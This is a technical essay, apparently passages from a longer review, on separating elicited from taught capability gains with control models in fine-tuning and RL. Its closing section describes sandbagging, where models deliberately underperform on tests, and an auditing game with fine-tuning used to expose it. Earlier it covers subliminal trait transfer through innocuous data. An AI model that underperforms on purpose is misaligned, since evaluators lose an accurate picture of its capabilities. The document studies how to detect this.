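If proof is only a combination of parts, such as algebra and simple logic, there could be an ideal control that has all the parts but has never put them together. Something like this occurs with very simple skills. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, pretrained models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens and gave them two short retrieval tests. In the first, the model read five people's birth years and had to give one of them. All 24 combinations of size and architecture scored at least 99%. In the second, the model read three people's birth years, then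 read that each of three more people was born in the same year as one of the first three, and had to give the birth year of one of the later three. Guessing among the three years would score 33%, and nearly every model was within 5 points of that. Only the largest models with the standard Transformer architecture did better, at about 50%.

These models could look up a stated year but mostly couldn't do so when they also had to follow a link between two people. But they may not be a perfectly clean middle case. The easier test doesn't separately check whether a model can follow the link, so the models may have lacked that skill. They may also have had a latent ability to combine the two steps. Allen-Zhu describes earlier experiments in which models had trouble comparing or classifying facts they knew unless they wrote the facts down first. An evaluator should therefore let a control model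 write out its steps before deciding that it can't combine them.

A control that has all the parts may also fail to learn to combine them from a small dataset. In another experiment that Allen-Zhu describes, models pretrained only on error-free mathematics solutions learned to correct mistakes only when fine-tuning lasted about as long as pretraining. If proof were as hard to add, a target that learned it from 500 examples would probably have had more than the parts to begin with, and the control's failure would be good evidence of elicitation. But some skills are easier to add, since the story model that had never seen a plot twist learned to write them from examples.

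### Small models and long solutions

In the 29-trace experiment, small models gained little from a reasoning model's long solutions. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, tested whether the form of the solutions matters. They took 7,500 competition mathematics problems and had one model write long solutions, with checking and second thoughts, and another write short ones. They then fine-tuned ten Qwen and Llama models on each set and averaged their scores on five mathematics tests. The Qwen2.5 models scored:

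| Parameters | After long solutions | After short solutions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8% | 19.5% | −4.7 points |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0% | 34.2% | −7.1 points |
| 3 billion | 40.3% | 43.4% | −3.1 points |
| 7 billion | 48.9% | 47.2% | +1.7 points |
| 14 billion | 59.2% | 54.3% | +4.9 points |
| 32 billion | 73.0% | 59.3% | +13.7 points |

The Llama models followed the same pattern. Those with 1 and 3 billion parameters did better with short solutions, by 3.7 and 0.6 points, and those with 8 and 70 billion did better with long ones, by just under 4 points each.

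Suppose an evaluator uses the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as the target and the 1.5-billion one as the control. Each model's starting score is the same whichever solutions it trains on, so switching from short to long solutions widens the gap by about 21 points, with the target gaining 13.7 points more and the control 7.1 points less. An evaluator who used only the long solutions could not see that about a third of the increase comes from the control learning less.

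The choice of teacher had a similar but weaker effect. The smallest Qwen model scored 3.5 points higher after training on solutions from a 3-billion-parameter model than after training on solutions from a 72-billion-parameter model. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 6.5 points higher with the larger teacher.

Li, Yue and colleagues suggest that small models struggle with long solutions partly because they have too little mathematical knowledge, which would be a missing prerequisite. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics was at much less of a disadvantage with these solutions than the general version of the same size, so size itself may not be the obstacle. But the specialised model may also have been trained on similar solutions, so although it is better prepared to serve as a control, it is also more likely to have the skill already.

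The words whose probability changed most in training were stylistic, such as "wait" and "but". A small model could learn to write "wait" without being able to find the mistake it should then correct. This might help explain the lower scores, although counting words can't confirm it.

Training on a mixture of one long solution to every four short ones brought the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 45.9%, above its score with either kind alone. The improvement is uncertain, because 1.5 points of the mixture's 2.5-point lead over short solutions come from three extra problems solved on one 40-question test. Still, an evaluator could train both models on such a mixture, which would keep the data identical while giving the control more solutions it can follow.

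The sizes of these effects are less certain than the pattern. Li, Yue and colleagues trained the largest models with low-rank adapters and the smaller ones with full fine-tuning, so the models differed in training method as well as size. They also cut off answers at about 16,000 tokens, which may have lowered the scores of models that had learned to write long answers.

### Testing and teaching the prerequisites

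The evaluator can test the control on algebra before fine-tuning it, but this works only if the evaluator knows which prerequisites matter and tests them in the form the demonstrations require. In Allen-Zhu's easier test, every model could find a birth year among five sentences. When 500 tokens of unrelated text came between the sentences, Transformers still scored at least 99.5%, but some models that compress their input into a fixed amount of memory fell to 72.5%. Similarly, a control might answer one-line algebra questions but lose track of the same algebra in a two-page proof. The evaluator could check for this by removing a line of algebra from the training proofs and asking the control to fill it in.

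If the control fails, the evaluator can teach it algebra before showing it the proofs. The lessons must not also teach proof, because the control is supposed to lack that skill.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) supplied a prerequisite in this way in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and some patterns in these numbers respond to particular subjects. For example, a good description of a pattern that responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" is "city names". The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to describe its own patterns and, as controls, trained other models on the same descriptions. One control, Llama-3.1-70B, is much more capable but uses longer lists of numbers, so it needed an extra layer to convert the 8B model's numbers into its own format.

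When this layer started from random values, the larger model scored 63.9 out of 100 on new patterns, against 76.0 for the target. In another run, the researchers first trained the layer on ordinary web text so that its output resembled the larger model's own numbers for the same text. The larger model then scored 74.1, which cut the difference from 12.1 points to 1.9. This extra training included no descriptions, so it can't have taught the skill directly, and most of the original difference came from the larger model's trouble reading its input.

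The preparation was less effective on two kinds of internal state that the training hadn't covered, where the differences fell from 38.0 to 16.8 points and from 21.8 to 13.4. The remaining differences could mean that the target has a real advantage or that the conversion is still imperfect, but the scores can't show which.

The target's predecessor, Llama-3-8B, scored 77.0 without such help, and an instruction-tuned version of the target scored 77.1, both about the same as the target. These closely related models presumably represent text much as the target does, so they had the prerequisite from the start. They would be poor controls for measuring whatever advantage the target had, because they shared it.

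### More data and more controls

The evaluator could also train the control on more proofs and see whether it catches up. This works only if the proofs can teach what the control is missing, and thousands more won't help much if they all use algebra without explaining it. So if the control's score stops rising, the evaluator can't tell whether the control lacks a prerequisite, the capacity to learn the skill, or something only the target has.

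Small datasets can exaggerate the target's lead. With 0.8% of the training data, the target, Llama-3.1-8B, reached 71% of its final score on one measure of its descriptions. Qwen3-8B, a control from another family, reached only 35% of its own final score, which was lower than Llama's. With all the data, Li, Guo and colleagues found a modest difference on new patterns, with 76.2 for Llama and 70.3 for Qwen.

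A series of controls is more informative if the evaluator also measures the prerequisite in each one. These results for the proof example are invented:

| Model | Score on algebra before fine-tuning | Gain on proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Control A | 20% | 2 points |
| Control B | 55% | 12 points |
| Control C | 90% | 30 points |
| Control D | 95% | 31 points |
| Target | 95% | 50 points |

The gain rises with algebra skill and then levels off. Control D is as good at algebra as the target but gains 19 points less, so a lack of algebra can't explain those 19 points. A lack of some other prerequisite, such as a grasp of logic, still could. The table also doesn't show whether controls C and D learned proof from the data or already had some of the skill. A series of controls helps most when weaker models can have the prerequisites before stronger ones develop the target skill. If both appear at the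 same point, no control will have one without the other.

### A control that is stronger overall

An evaluator could instead choose a control that is more capable than the target but lacks the one thing being tested. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) used this design, called cross-prediction, to study whether language models know things about themselves that outsiders can't learn from examples of their behaviour. Any other model can serve as the control, because even a more capable one doesn't have the target's weights.

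The questions were about hypothetical replies. For example, the researchers might give a model the start of a sentence and ask what the second character of its continuation would be. The model had to answer without writing the continuation first. They found the right answer by running the model on the original prompt.

They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 examples about its own behaviour, then trained GPT-4o on the same number and mixture of examples about that fine-tuned Llama model. They tested both on six datasets that they had left out of training. They also swapped the roles:

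| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

GPT-4o was the more capable model overall, so it's unlikely that it did worse because it couldn't understand the questions. The swap is further evidence against this explanation, because a model that was simply better at this kind of prediction should have done better in both rows. More data didn't close the gap either. In a separate analysis, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

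The models also picked up information that wasn't in the training examples, which gave only each model's most likely answer, not how often it gave other answers. On one task, Llama's error in estimating these frequencies fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after it trained on its own behaviour, while GPT-4o's error in predicting Llama was still 21.3 after training.

This is strong evidence that the target used something other than the shared data, but it doesn't show that the target could already predict itself. Before training, GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about itself was 32.6%, only slightly better than always giving the most common answer. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may internally simulate its reply and then work out the property it was asked about. The ability to produce the reply came from earlier training, but the 30,000 examples may have taught the model to answer questions about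 that reply. Having its own weights would then be a prerequisite for self-prediction that no control can acquire, rather than the skill itself.

The advantage was also limited to certain tasks. In predicting whether a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would change Llama's answer, GPT-4o was right 76.5% of the time and Llama 74.5%. In predicting properties of long replies, such as the main character's name in a story, models trained on their own behaviour did no better than guessing the most common answer.

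### Later tests of cross-prediction

Li, Guo and colleagues did find an advantage with hints, which were suggested answers added to multiple-choice questions. They trained models to predict whether and how Qwen3-8B's answer would change without the hint. Qwen3-8B got the full prediction right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama-3.1-8B.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of prompt changes. In one case, a model usually misread a short function whose inputs were named "max" and "min", but the mistake almost vanished when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". They trained Qwen3-8B and an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of such changes on themselves and on each other, using 23,944 examples in every case. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. Claude Opus 4.8, a more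 capable model that was not trained on either model's behaviour, did about as well or slightly better. Much of what the models could predict may therefore have been visible in the conversation.

Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why their result differs from the one with hints. The self-prediction advantage may be fragile. Or a model may have to learn how the target usually behaves before it can benefit from access to its own weights. A model has little to learn about the target's habits with hints but a lot with thousands of different prompts, and perhaps neither model finished learning them. If both models lack a prerequisite, its absence could then hide a gap between them as well as create one.

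Tests that use prompting instead of training also give conflicting results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers were more useful for predicting their behaviour than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) asked models to judge the temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are) used to produce a piece of text. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) reports that models judging their own text were no more accurate than other models given the same prompt and text.

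Researchers disagree about what a self-prediction advantage consists of, even where one exists. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model could produce the cross-prediction result by simulating its own reply, without monitoring its internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the advantage to each model's access to the concepts it has learned rather than to explicit awareness of how it processes them.

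A stronger control is much harder to find for most other skills. To test proof writing, for example, the evaluator would need a model that is better than the target at algebra and logic but has never learned to prove anything. A developer might build one by leaving proofs out of pretraining, but would also have to leave out most textbooks that teach algebra.

### An upper limit on the elicited gain

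If the evaluator hasn't verified the control's prerequisites, the gap can still limit how much of the target's gain was elicited. Rearranging the equation for the control's gain gives

elicited gain = gap + h − m

The gap is therefore an upper limit on the elicited gain whenever h is no larger than m. For this to hold, the control must have learned no better than the target would have without its latent skill, and the control's own latent skill must have added no more points than its missing prerequisites cost it. The two models must also have received equivalent training, and their gains must be comparable on the scale used. In the proof example, the elicited gain could then be anything from 0 to 48 points, and the target learned at least 2 points from the data, the amount the control gained.

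The gap between the target's gain and the control's is not a reliable upper limit on the target's elicited gain if the control has many of the prerequisites and a lot of latent skill. If the target gains 50 points and the control gains 40, 25 of them from its own latent skill, the gap is only 10 points, but the target's elicited gain could be 35. An evaluator who wants an upper limit should therefore prefer a control that lacks some prerequisites to one that may have the latent skill.

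If the control is too weak, as with random networks on language tasks, the upper limit it sets on the target's elicited gain is too high to be useful. Teaching the control the missing prerequisites can lower that limit. For example, if algebra lessons that contain no proofs raise the control's gain from 2 points to 31, the limit falls from 48 points to 19.

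## When identical data does not give identical training

The gap can put a limit on the elicited gain only if the two models received equivalent training, and giving both the same dataset doesn't guarantee that. The models may need different training settings, or the demonstrations may be closer in style to what one of them already produces. In RL, the models train on different answers because each generates its own.

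### Formats and settings

The same demonstration can be longer for one model than for another, because models from different families usually split text into tokens differently. Suppose a protocol and its explanation come to 1,800 tokens for the target and 2,300 for the control, and the training software cuts every example off at 2,000. If the explanation comes last, the control is not trained on the end of it.

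Chat models also expect a template, a fixed set of markers that separate the user's question from the model's answer. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that adding the official template substantially lowered the scores of two Qwen2.5 base models on MATH-500. When they trained one of these, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with RL, much of its apparent gain only restored the score it already reached without the template. A control model whose score the template didn't lower would have no such loss to recover, so the gap between the two models' gains would depend on the evaluator's choice of format.

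Other changes to the prompt also strongly affect the same model's performance. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that a prompt unrelated to the task improved the model's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model whose reasoning has improved through RL should at least beat what ordinary prompting, such as including solved examples, achieves without training. An evaluator can apply this standard to both models by finding a good simple prompt for each before measuring any gain.

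Using the same learning rate isn't necessarily fair either. In the comparison of model generations, several newer models lost accuracy when trained at a learning rate that suited the older ones. Using the same number of passes over the data can also be unfair, because three passes over 500 demonstrations might be enough for the target while the control is still improving. Evaluators can instead give each model the same number of trial runs, choose its best settings using demonstrations outside the training set, and compare their best results. The training is no longer identical, but the comparison better reflects what each model could have learned from the data.

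### Demonstrations in one model's own style

A model that has already learned one way of reasoning may lose skill when it trains on demonstrations that use another. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* with Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, and Qwen3-8B-Base, the pretrained version without its later training. They produced two sets of answers for 80,000 examples of programming-contest questions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote the first set alone. For the second, it wrote the parts that solve the problem, while Qwen3-8B wrote the final answer and connecting phrases such as "Okay, let's see".

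Qwen3-8B started at 18.8% on OJBench, a programming test. Training on the first set of answers lowered its score to 8.7%, and training on the second raised it to 25.4%. Its base version improved with both sets, reaching about 7.3% and 7.8%, according to the differences that Huang and colleagues report. With Qwen3-8B as the target and its base version as the control, the gap between their gains is therefore negative for the first set. Switching to the second set raises the target's final score by 16.7 points and the control's by only 0.4, so the gap grows by about 16 points. On LiveCodeBench-Pro, another programming test, it grows by 7.5 points.

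Style can also change the gap between two reasoning models. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a more capable model from the same family, and trained each model on answers that gpt-oss had written with the other. Their results give these gains on OJBench:

| Who wrote the answers | Gain of Qwen3-30B-A3B | Gain of Qwen3-8B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b alone | 1.7 points | −10.0 points | 11.7 points |
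| gpt-oss-120b with Qwen3-30B-A3B | 10.1 points | 4.7 points | 5.4 points |
| gpt-oss-120b with Qwen3-8B | 7.3 points | 6.7 points | 0.6 points |

An evaluator might conclude from the first set of answers that the larger model had a latent skill the smaller one lacked, but would probably conclude from the last set that the data had taught both models equally.

Style may not explain all of this, because the mixed answers also scored 11 points higher on OJBench than those by gpt-oss alone when Huang and colleagues limited all answers to 40,000 tokens. The gpt-oss answers more often needed more tokens. Familiar wording alone also didn't prevent a drop in performance. Training Qwen3-8B on reasoning it had written itself after seeing gpt-oss's solution still lowered its score to 14.2%. An evaluator can check for these effects by preparing the same demonstrations in two or three styles and seeing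 whether the gap remains.

### Signals that only related models pick up

Demonstrations can also contain information that no reader would notice and only closely related models can learn. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a model a liking for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the numbers, and it preferred owls too, although nothing in the data referred to them. The preference generally didn't pass to a model with a different base. In a small experiment with handwritten digits, a network learned to recognise digits from a teacher's outputs that had nothing to do with digits, but only if both networks had started from the same weights.

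Cloud and colleagues' explanation is that when two networks share their starting weights, training one to imitate the other's outputs moves its weights in a similar direction to the other's, whatever the outputs are about. A network with different starting weights represents things differently, so training it on the same outputs doesn't have this effect.

This matters if the target, or a model developed from it, writes the demonstrations. The target could then gain something from them that an unrelated control can't, even if the control has every prerequisite and the target had no latent skill. The experiments with language models transferred preferences and other traits rather than skills like protocol debugging, so the effect on a real gap may be small. Evaluators can avoid the problem by having a model unrelated to both the target and the control write the demonstrations.

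### Why reinforcement learning is harder to match

In a common RL method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model makes several attempts at each question. Training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If all the attempts at a question earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

Two models can therefore learn from entirely different questions in the same dataset. In this invented example, each model makes 16 attempts at three protocols:

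| Protocol | Target's correct attempts | Control's correct attempts | Which model learns from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16 | 8 | Only the control |
| Moderate | 8 | 0 | Only the target |
| Hard | 0 | 0 | Neither |

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, measured how much the starting point matters. They used RL to train four models to produce a particular film quotation, with a reward only when the whole quotation appeared:

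| Model | How often it produced the quotation before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.5% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% |

The gap between the first two models grew from 3 points to 90. After some fine-tuning raised Qwen3-1.7B's starting rate to 14%, RL took it to 98.7%, so an inability to learn the quotation can't explain the gap. Qwen3-8B, the largest of the four, learned nothing because it never produced the quotation and so never earned a reward.

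A different reward can also change the result. When Clay and colleagues gave partial credit for text close to the quotation, Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50%. On one AIME problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 3.9% to 10.2% when only the right final answer earned a reward, but to 92.2% when correct intermediate steps did too. A control may therefore fail with all-or-nothing rewards only because it succeeds too rarely for training to begin.

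The program that checks the answers can also favour one model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit in which four configurations of mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the correct one but written differently. If the control writes its answers in a form that the checker rejects, it receives fewer rewards for equally good work.

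Incorrect rewards also harm some models' training more than others'. In one study in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% when none were. Llama-3.1-8B's training collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were reversed.

### Storing and reusing one set of attempts

An evaluator can remove some of these differences by storing one set of attempts with their rewards and training both models on it, as in the OLMo-2 checkpoint experiment. A model that can't produce a successful attempt itself then still trains on any successful ones in the set. If each model also trains on the other's attempts, the evaluator can separate the effect of which model wrote the attempts from the effect of which model trained on them.

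However, this is no longer ordinary RL. GRPO assumes that the model in training is almost the same as the one that made the attempts, usually a slightly older copy of itself. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, set out the standard correction for small differences, which multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio

r = probability of the token in the model being trained / probability of the token in the model that wrote it

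Suppose the target wrote a crucial step and gave one of its tokens a probability of 40%, while the control gives that token 2%. Then r is 0.05, and the control learns very little from the token, although this may be the step it most needs to learn. If the probabilities are reversed, r is 20. GRPO would then ignore the token in an attempt with an above-average reward, because it limits how much each update can increase a token's probability. In an attempt with a below-average reward, it would lower the token's probability far too much.

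Leaving out the correction creates another problem, because the target's successful attempts then work much like demonstrations and can teach the control a skill it would never have discovered through RL. The attempts may also be in a style that suits the target better than the control.

Stored attempts don't change as the models improve. In ordinary RL, once a model begins to succeed, it soon trains on its own better attempts, which is how Qwen2-7B went from 3.5% to 99.9%. The comparison therefore measures what each model can learn from the stored attempts, which may be much less than it would gain from RL with the same questions and rewards.

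### Gains from random rewards

Models can respond very differently even to rewards that contain no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train ten models on the same mathematics questions with several kinds of reward. In the random version, a coin toss decided each reward, as in the OLMo-2 experiment. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on MATH-500, gained 21.4 points with random rewards and 29.1 with rewards for correct answers. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

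An evaluator who used the Qwen model as the target and a Llama model as the control would find a gap of roughly 20 points or more. Rewards assigned by coin toss can't teach mathematics, so the Qwen model's gain must have come from something already in its weights. Researchers have proposed three explanations for the gain: pretraining habits that GRPO strengthens, memorised test problems, and general strength at mathematics.

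### Habits from pretraining

Shao and colleagues point to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code. Before RL, 65% of its answers contained code, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. During training with random rewards, the share of answers with code rose as high as 95.6%, and accuracy rose too.

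To test whether the code caused the improvement, the researchers made models begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Without any training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15 points and lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's by 21.6, so strengthening the same habit could help one model and harm another. But code doesn't explain every gain. When the researchers gave no reward to answers containing Python, rewarding answers for their format no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but rewarding selected wrong answers still raised its MATH-500 score as much as before.

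Random rewards should push the model in every direction equally, so it is less clear how they could strengthen a habit. In the first version of their paper, Shao and colleagues suggested that the cause was clipping, the part of GRPO that limits changes in a token's probability, but left the exact mechanism to future work. In their February 2026 revision, they give clipping as the explanation.

The clipping limit is usually 20% of the token's previous probability. Wu and colleagues illustrate the effect with a token that has a probability of 85%. Its upper limit is 102%, which it can never reach, so clipping can counteract a large fall in its probability but not a rise. A token at 50% has limits of 40% and 60% and mostly stays between them, where clipping has no effect. Over many updates, the model becomes more likely to do what it already did most of the time.

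Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved with clipping, while runs without it got better or worse by chance. Chen and colleagues copied their main settings and found almost the opposite, as scores often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens, and Chen and colleagues calculate that ordinary random changes were at least 17 times as large as its effect. Their results cast doubt on clipping as the cause of the improvement, but the model could still have strengthened its coding habit in some other way.

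### Memorised test problems

Wu and colleagues argue that the Qwen model had memorized the test. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question exactly 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of the truncated questions correctly. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, the Qwen model's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

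They then generated random arithmetic problems that no model could have seen and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. The model improved steadily with correct rewards, but random ones didn't reliably help. This fits the memorisation account, but the new problems were also very different from those in MATH-500. They consisted of long calculations, often with many decimal places, and the correct rewards gave partial credit for close answers. A habit that helps with competition problems might not help with these calculations.

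Shao and colleagues' results on AIME are a closer comparison, because the style of the competition changes little from year to year. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 problems by 10.2 points, which is only about three problems. On the 2025 problems, which came out too late for any of the models to have trained on them, rewards that didn't depend on the true answers changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

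Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorisation inside the models. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with rewards for wrong answers, it became better at predicting the correct answers to MATH-500 problems but worse at predicting the full text, including the questions. Llama and OLMo models became worse at both. They could also raise or lower the Qwen model's performance on memorised problems by adjusting the strength of certain internal units.

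But the Qwen model also improved slightly on LiveMathBench, where Yan and colleagues found no sign of memorisation. It improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues attribute this smaller gain to better formatting and latent abilities, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

### General strength

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help any model that is already strong enough on the training questions. A Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek R1's reasoning improved with random rewards about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve. On harder training questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did not improve either, while the Llama model and a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model still did.

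These results show that the effect isn't unique to Qwen2.5-Math models, but they don't rule out memorisation. Chen and colleagues acknowledge signs that MATH-500 was in the training data of both the Llama model's base and its teacher. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did improve on MATH-500, but more slowly.

Their theory has a further weakness. If a model makes G attempts at a question and n of them are correct, correct rewards push it towards the correct attempts by a total of n(G − n)/G. Chen and colleagues show that random rewards lose the same amount on average:

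expected loss = n(G − n)/G

With 16 attempts, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct. This helps explain why strong models' scores fluctuate less. But the loss is also 1.75 when only 2 are correct, and in every case it cancels the whole push that correct rewards would have given. So on average, random rewards don't push weak or strong models towards correct answers. The formula explains why they might do a strong model little harm, but not why its score would rise.

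### The dispute in late 2026

Clay and colleagues' experiments, published in August 2026, support a broader version of the habit explanation. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards on 100 mathematics questions, and its mathematics scores rose. When they used 10,000 varied chat prompts instead, the model barely improved on one mathematics test and got worse on another. An OLMo 3 model trained on 100 mathematics questions became slightly more certain of its answers, but its GSM8K score fell from 86% to about 32%.

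Clay and colleagues conclude that random rewards on a narrow set of questions make a model repeat what it already tends to do. This helps only if the model already tends to answer correctly. The narrow set was also much smaller, so the model saw each question more often, and they believe this repetition drives the effect. Their account doesn't depend on clipping. It is also compatible with memorisation, since a memorised answer is one the model is already likely to give.

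By late 2026, there was strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised much of MATH-500, but researchers had not settled how much of its gain came from memory. Some also doubted that the effect was robust. According to Chen and colleagues, Oertell and colleagues (2025) attributed the reported gains to details of the algorithm and the tests, and found that random rewards didn't consistently help. In an experiment included in Gupta and Joshi's October 2026 survey, Qwen2.5-7B learned nothing once the rewards for half the questions were reversed.

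### When a gap reflects memorised answers

If the Qwen model's extra points came from memorised problems, fine-tuning elicited them in the sense that the information was already in its weights. But they wouldn't measure a latent ability to solve new problems, which is the ability evaluators usually care about. Similarly, a target pretrained on web pages containing the test protocols and their answers could score far above a control that wasn't, even if neither could find an error in a new protocol.

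Memorisation can also hide a gap between the stronger model and the control. In Wu and colleagues' test, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the ends of 21.2% of MATH-500 questions. A control from the same family may have memorised many of the same answers, which would make an elicited gain look taught.

Evaluators can check for memorized test questions by giving both models incomplete versions, as Wu and colleagues did, and by measuring the gap again on newer questions. They can also train the target with random rewards. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards produced about three quarters of the gain from correct rewards, so most of that gain didn't require information about which answers were right. The other 7.7 points could have been taught, or could come from latent skill that only accurate rewards bring out.

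## Using the baseline in dangerous-capability evaluations

A search of system cards, risk reports and testing guidance from 2025 and 2026 by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, AISI and METR found no release evaluation in which evaluators reported fine-tuning a weaker or earlier model on the target's data to explain the target's gain. The search wasn't exhaustive, and developers may run such comparisons without publishing them.

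### What evaluators do instead

One reason for the absence may be that evaluators don't often fine-tune the target on the task either. Greenblatt and colleagues wrote in 2024 that major AI companies planned to use fine-tuning in their evaluations. But on the LessWrong forum post *AI companies should be safety testing the most capable*, a commenter who had worked on early dangerous-capability tests almost three years before was "surprised and sad" that task-specific fine-tuning still wasn't the norm.

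The guidance also focuses mainly on avoiding scores that are too low. AISI says good elicitation helps avoid underestimating what models can do. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends about as much enhancement, including fine-tuning, as a motivated bad actor would carry out. The paper leaves open how much enhancement is enough, because there is always some way to raise the score further. An evaluator who only wants to avoid underestimates doesn't need to know where a gain came from.

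OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss come closest to using a control. The developers had roughly halved the amount of some biology-related data in the model's pretraining. To find out whether this had weakened it, Wallace and colleagues gave o4-mini, an OpenAI model without that reduction, the same anti-refusal training as gpt-oss. The two models had similar general ability and did about equally well on biology. This compares two models after the same fine-tuning, but o4-mini wasn't weaker, and it didn't receive the biology training whose effect an evaluator might want to explain.

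Wallace and colleagues looked for the source of the gain by separately testing a version of gpt-oss trained only to stop refusing. They concluded that most of the improvement in biology came from this training and from web browsing. Their training data also included a real version of the protocol task, in which gpt-oss had to find errors that o3, another OpenAI model, had inserted into published protocols. After this training, gpt-oss still fell short of human experts at debugging protocols. Part of the test used unpublished protocols with errors written by people with doctorates in biology, so learning the kinds of errors o3 tended to insert would have helped little there.

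In hacking exercises, training produced hardly any gain, so a control with weaker models would have added little. Training on 264 challenges raised the score on professional-level challenges slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. Supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions didn't help either, even after gpt-oss had reworded them in its own style.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compares its models with rival open models and concludes from this only that the release is unlikely to significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

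Anthropic has used a design that resembles half of the baseline. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report of the same name, the company fine-tuned base models on transcripts of its own models' work to test how well its defences prevent competitors from copying a model's skills this way. An attack counts as successful if it uses roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement in areas such as coding, hacking or biology. Like a control's gain, the result measures what data can teach another model, but it isn't used to explain a target's gain.

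Some capabilities have no suitable test score to start from. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the limit of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work. Anthropic therefore based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, which doesn't provide the scores needed to compare models' gains.

Anthropic also checks for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, and has done so by having a model read answers rather than by fine-tuning. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a commentary on the company's own account, quotes Anthropic as reviewing a random sample of 1,000 answers. *Sandbagging*, a summary, gives the same number for Claude Mythos Preview, with 597 of the answers coming from a version trained not to refuse biology tasks.

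### When innocent models improve too

Fine-tuning looks like a more direct check for sandbagging, since a model that has been underperforming on purpose should improve suddenly when trained. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests, and another team had to identify those two. After reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal states, the second team classified only one of the five correctly and suspected all three models that were not sandbagging.

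The second team was then allowed to train the models. It fine-tuned them on a single correct solution to a task and looked for large gains. This always brought out the hidden ability, but models that were hiding nothing improved as well:

| Model | Hiding ability on this test? | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | No | GPQA Diamond | 55% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | No | BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) | 61% | 71% |
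| Maple | No | Noughts and crosses | 5% | 59% |
| Baobab | No | Noughts and crosses | 28% | 98% |
| Cedar | Yes | GPQA Diamond | 37% | 54% |
| Oak | Yes | Hacking exercises | 28% | 64% |

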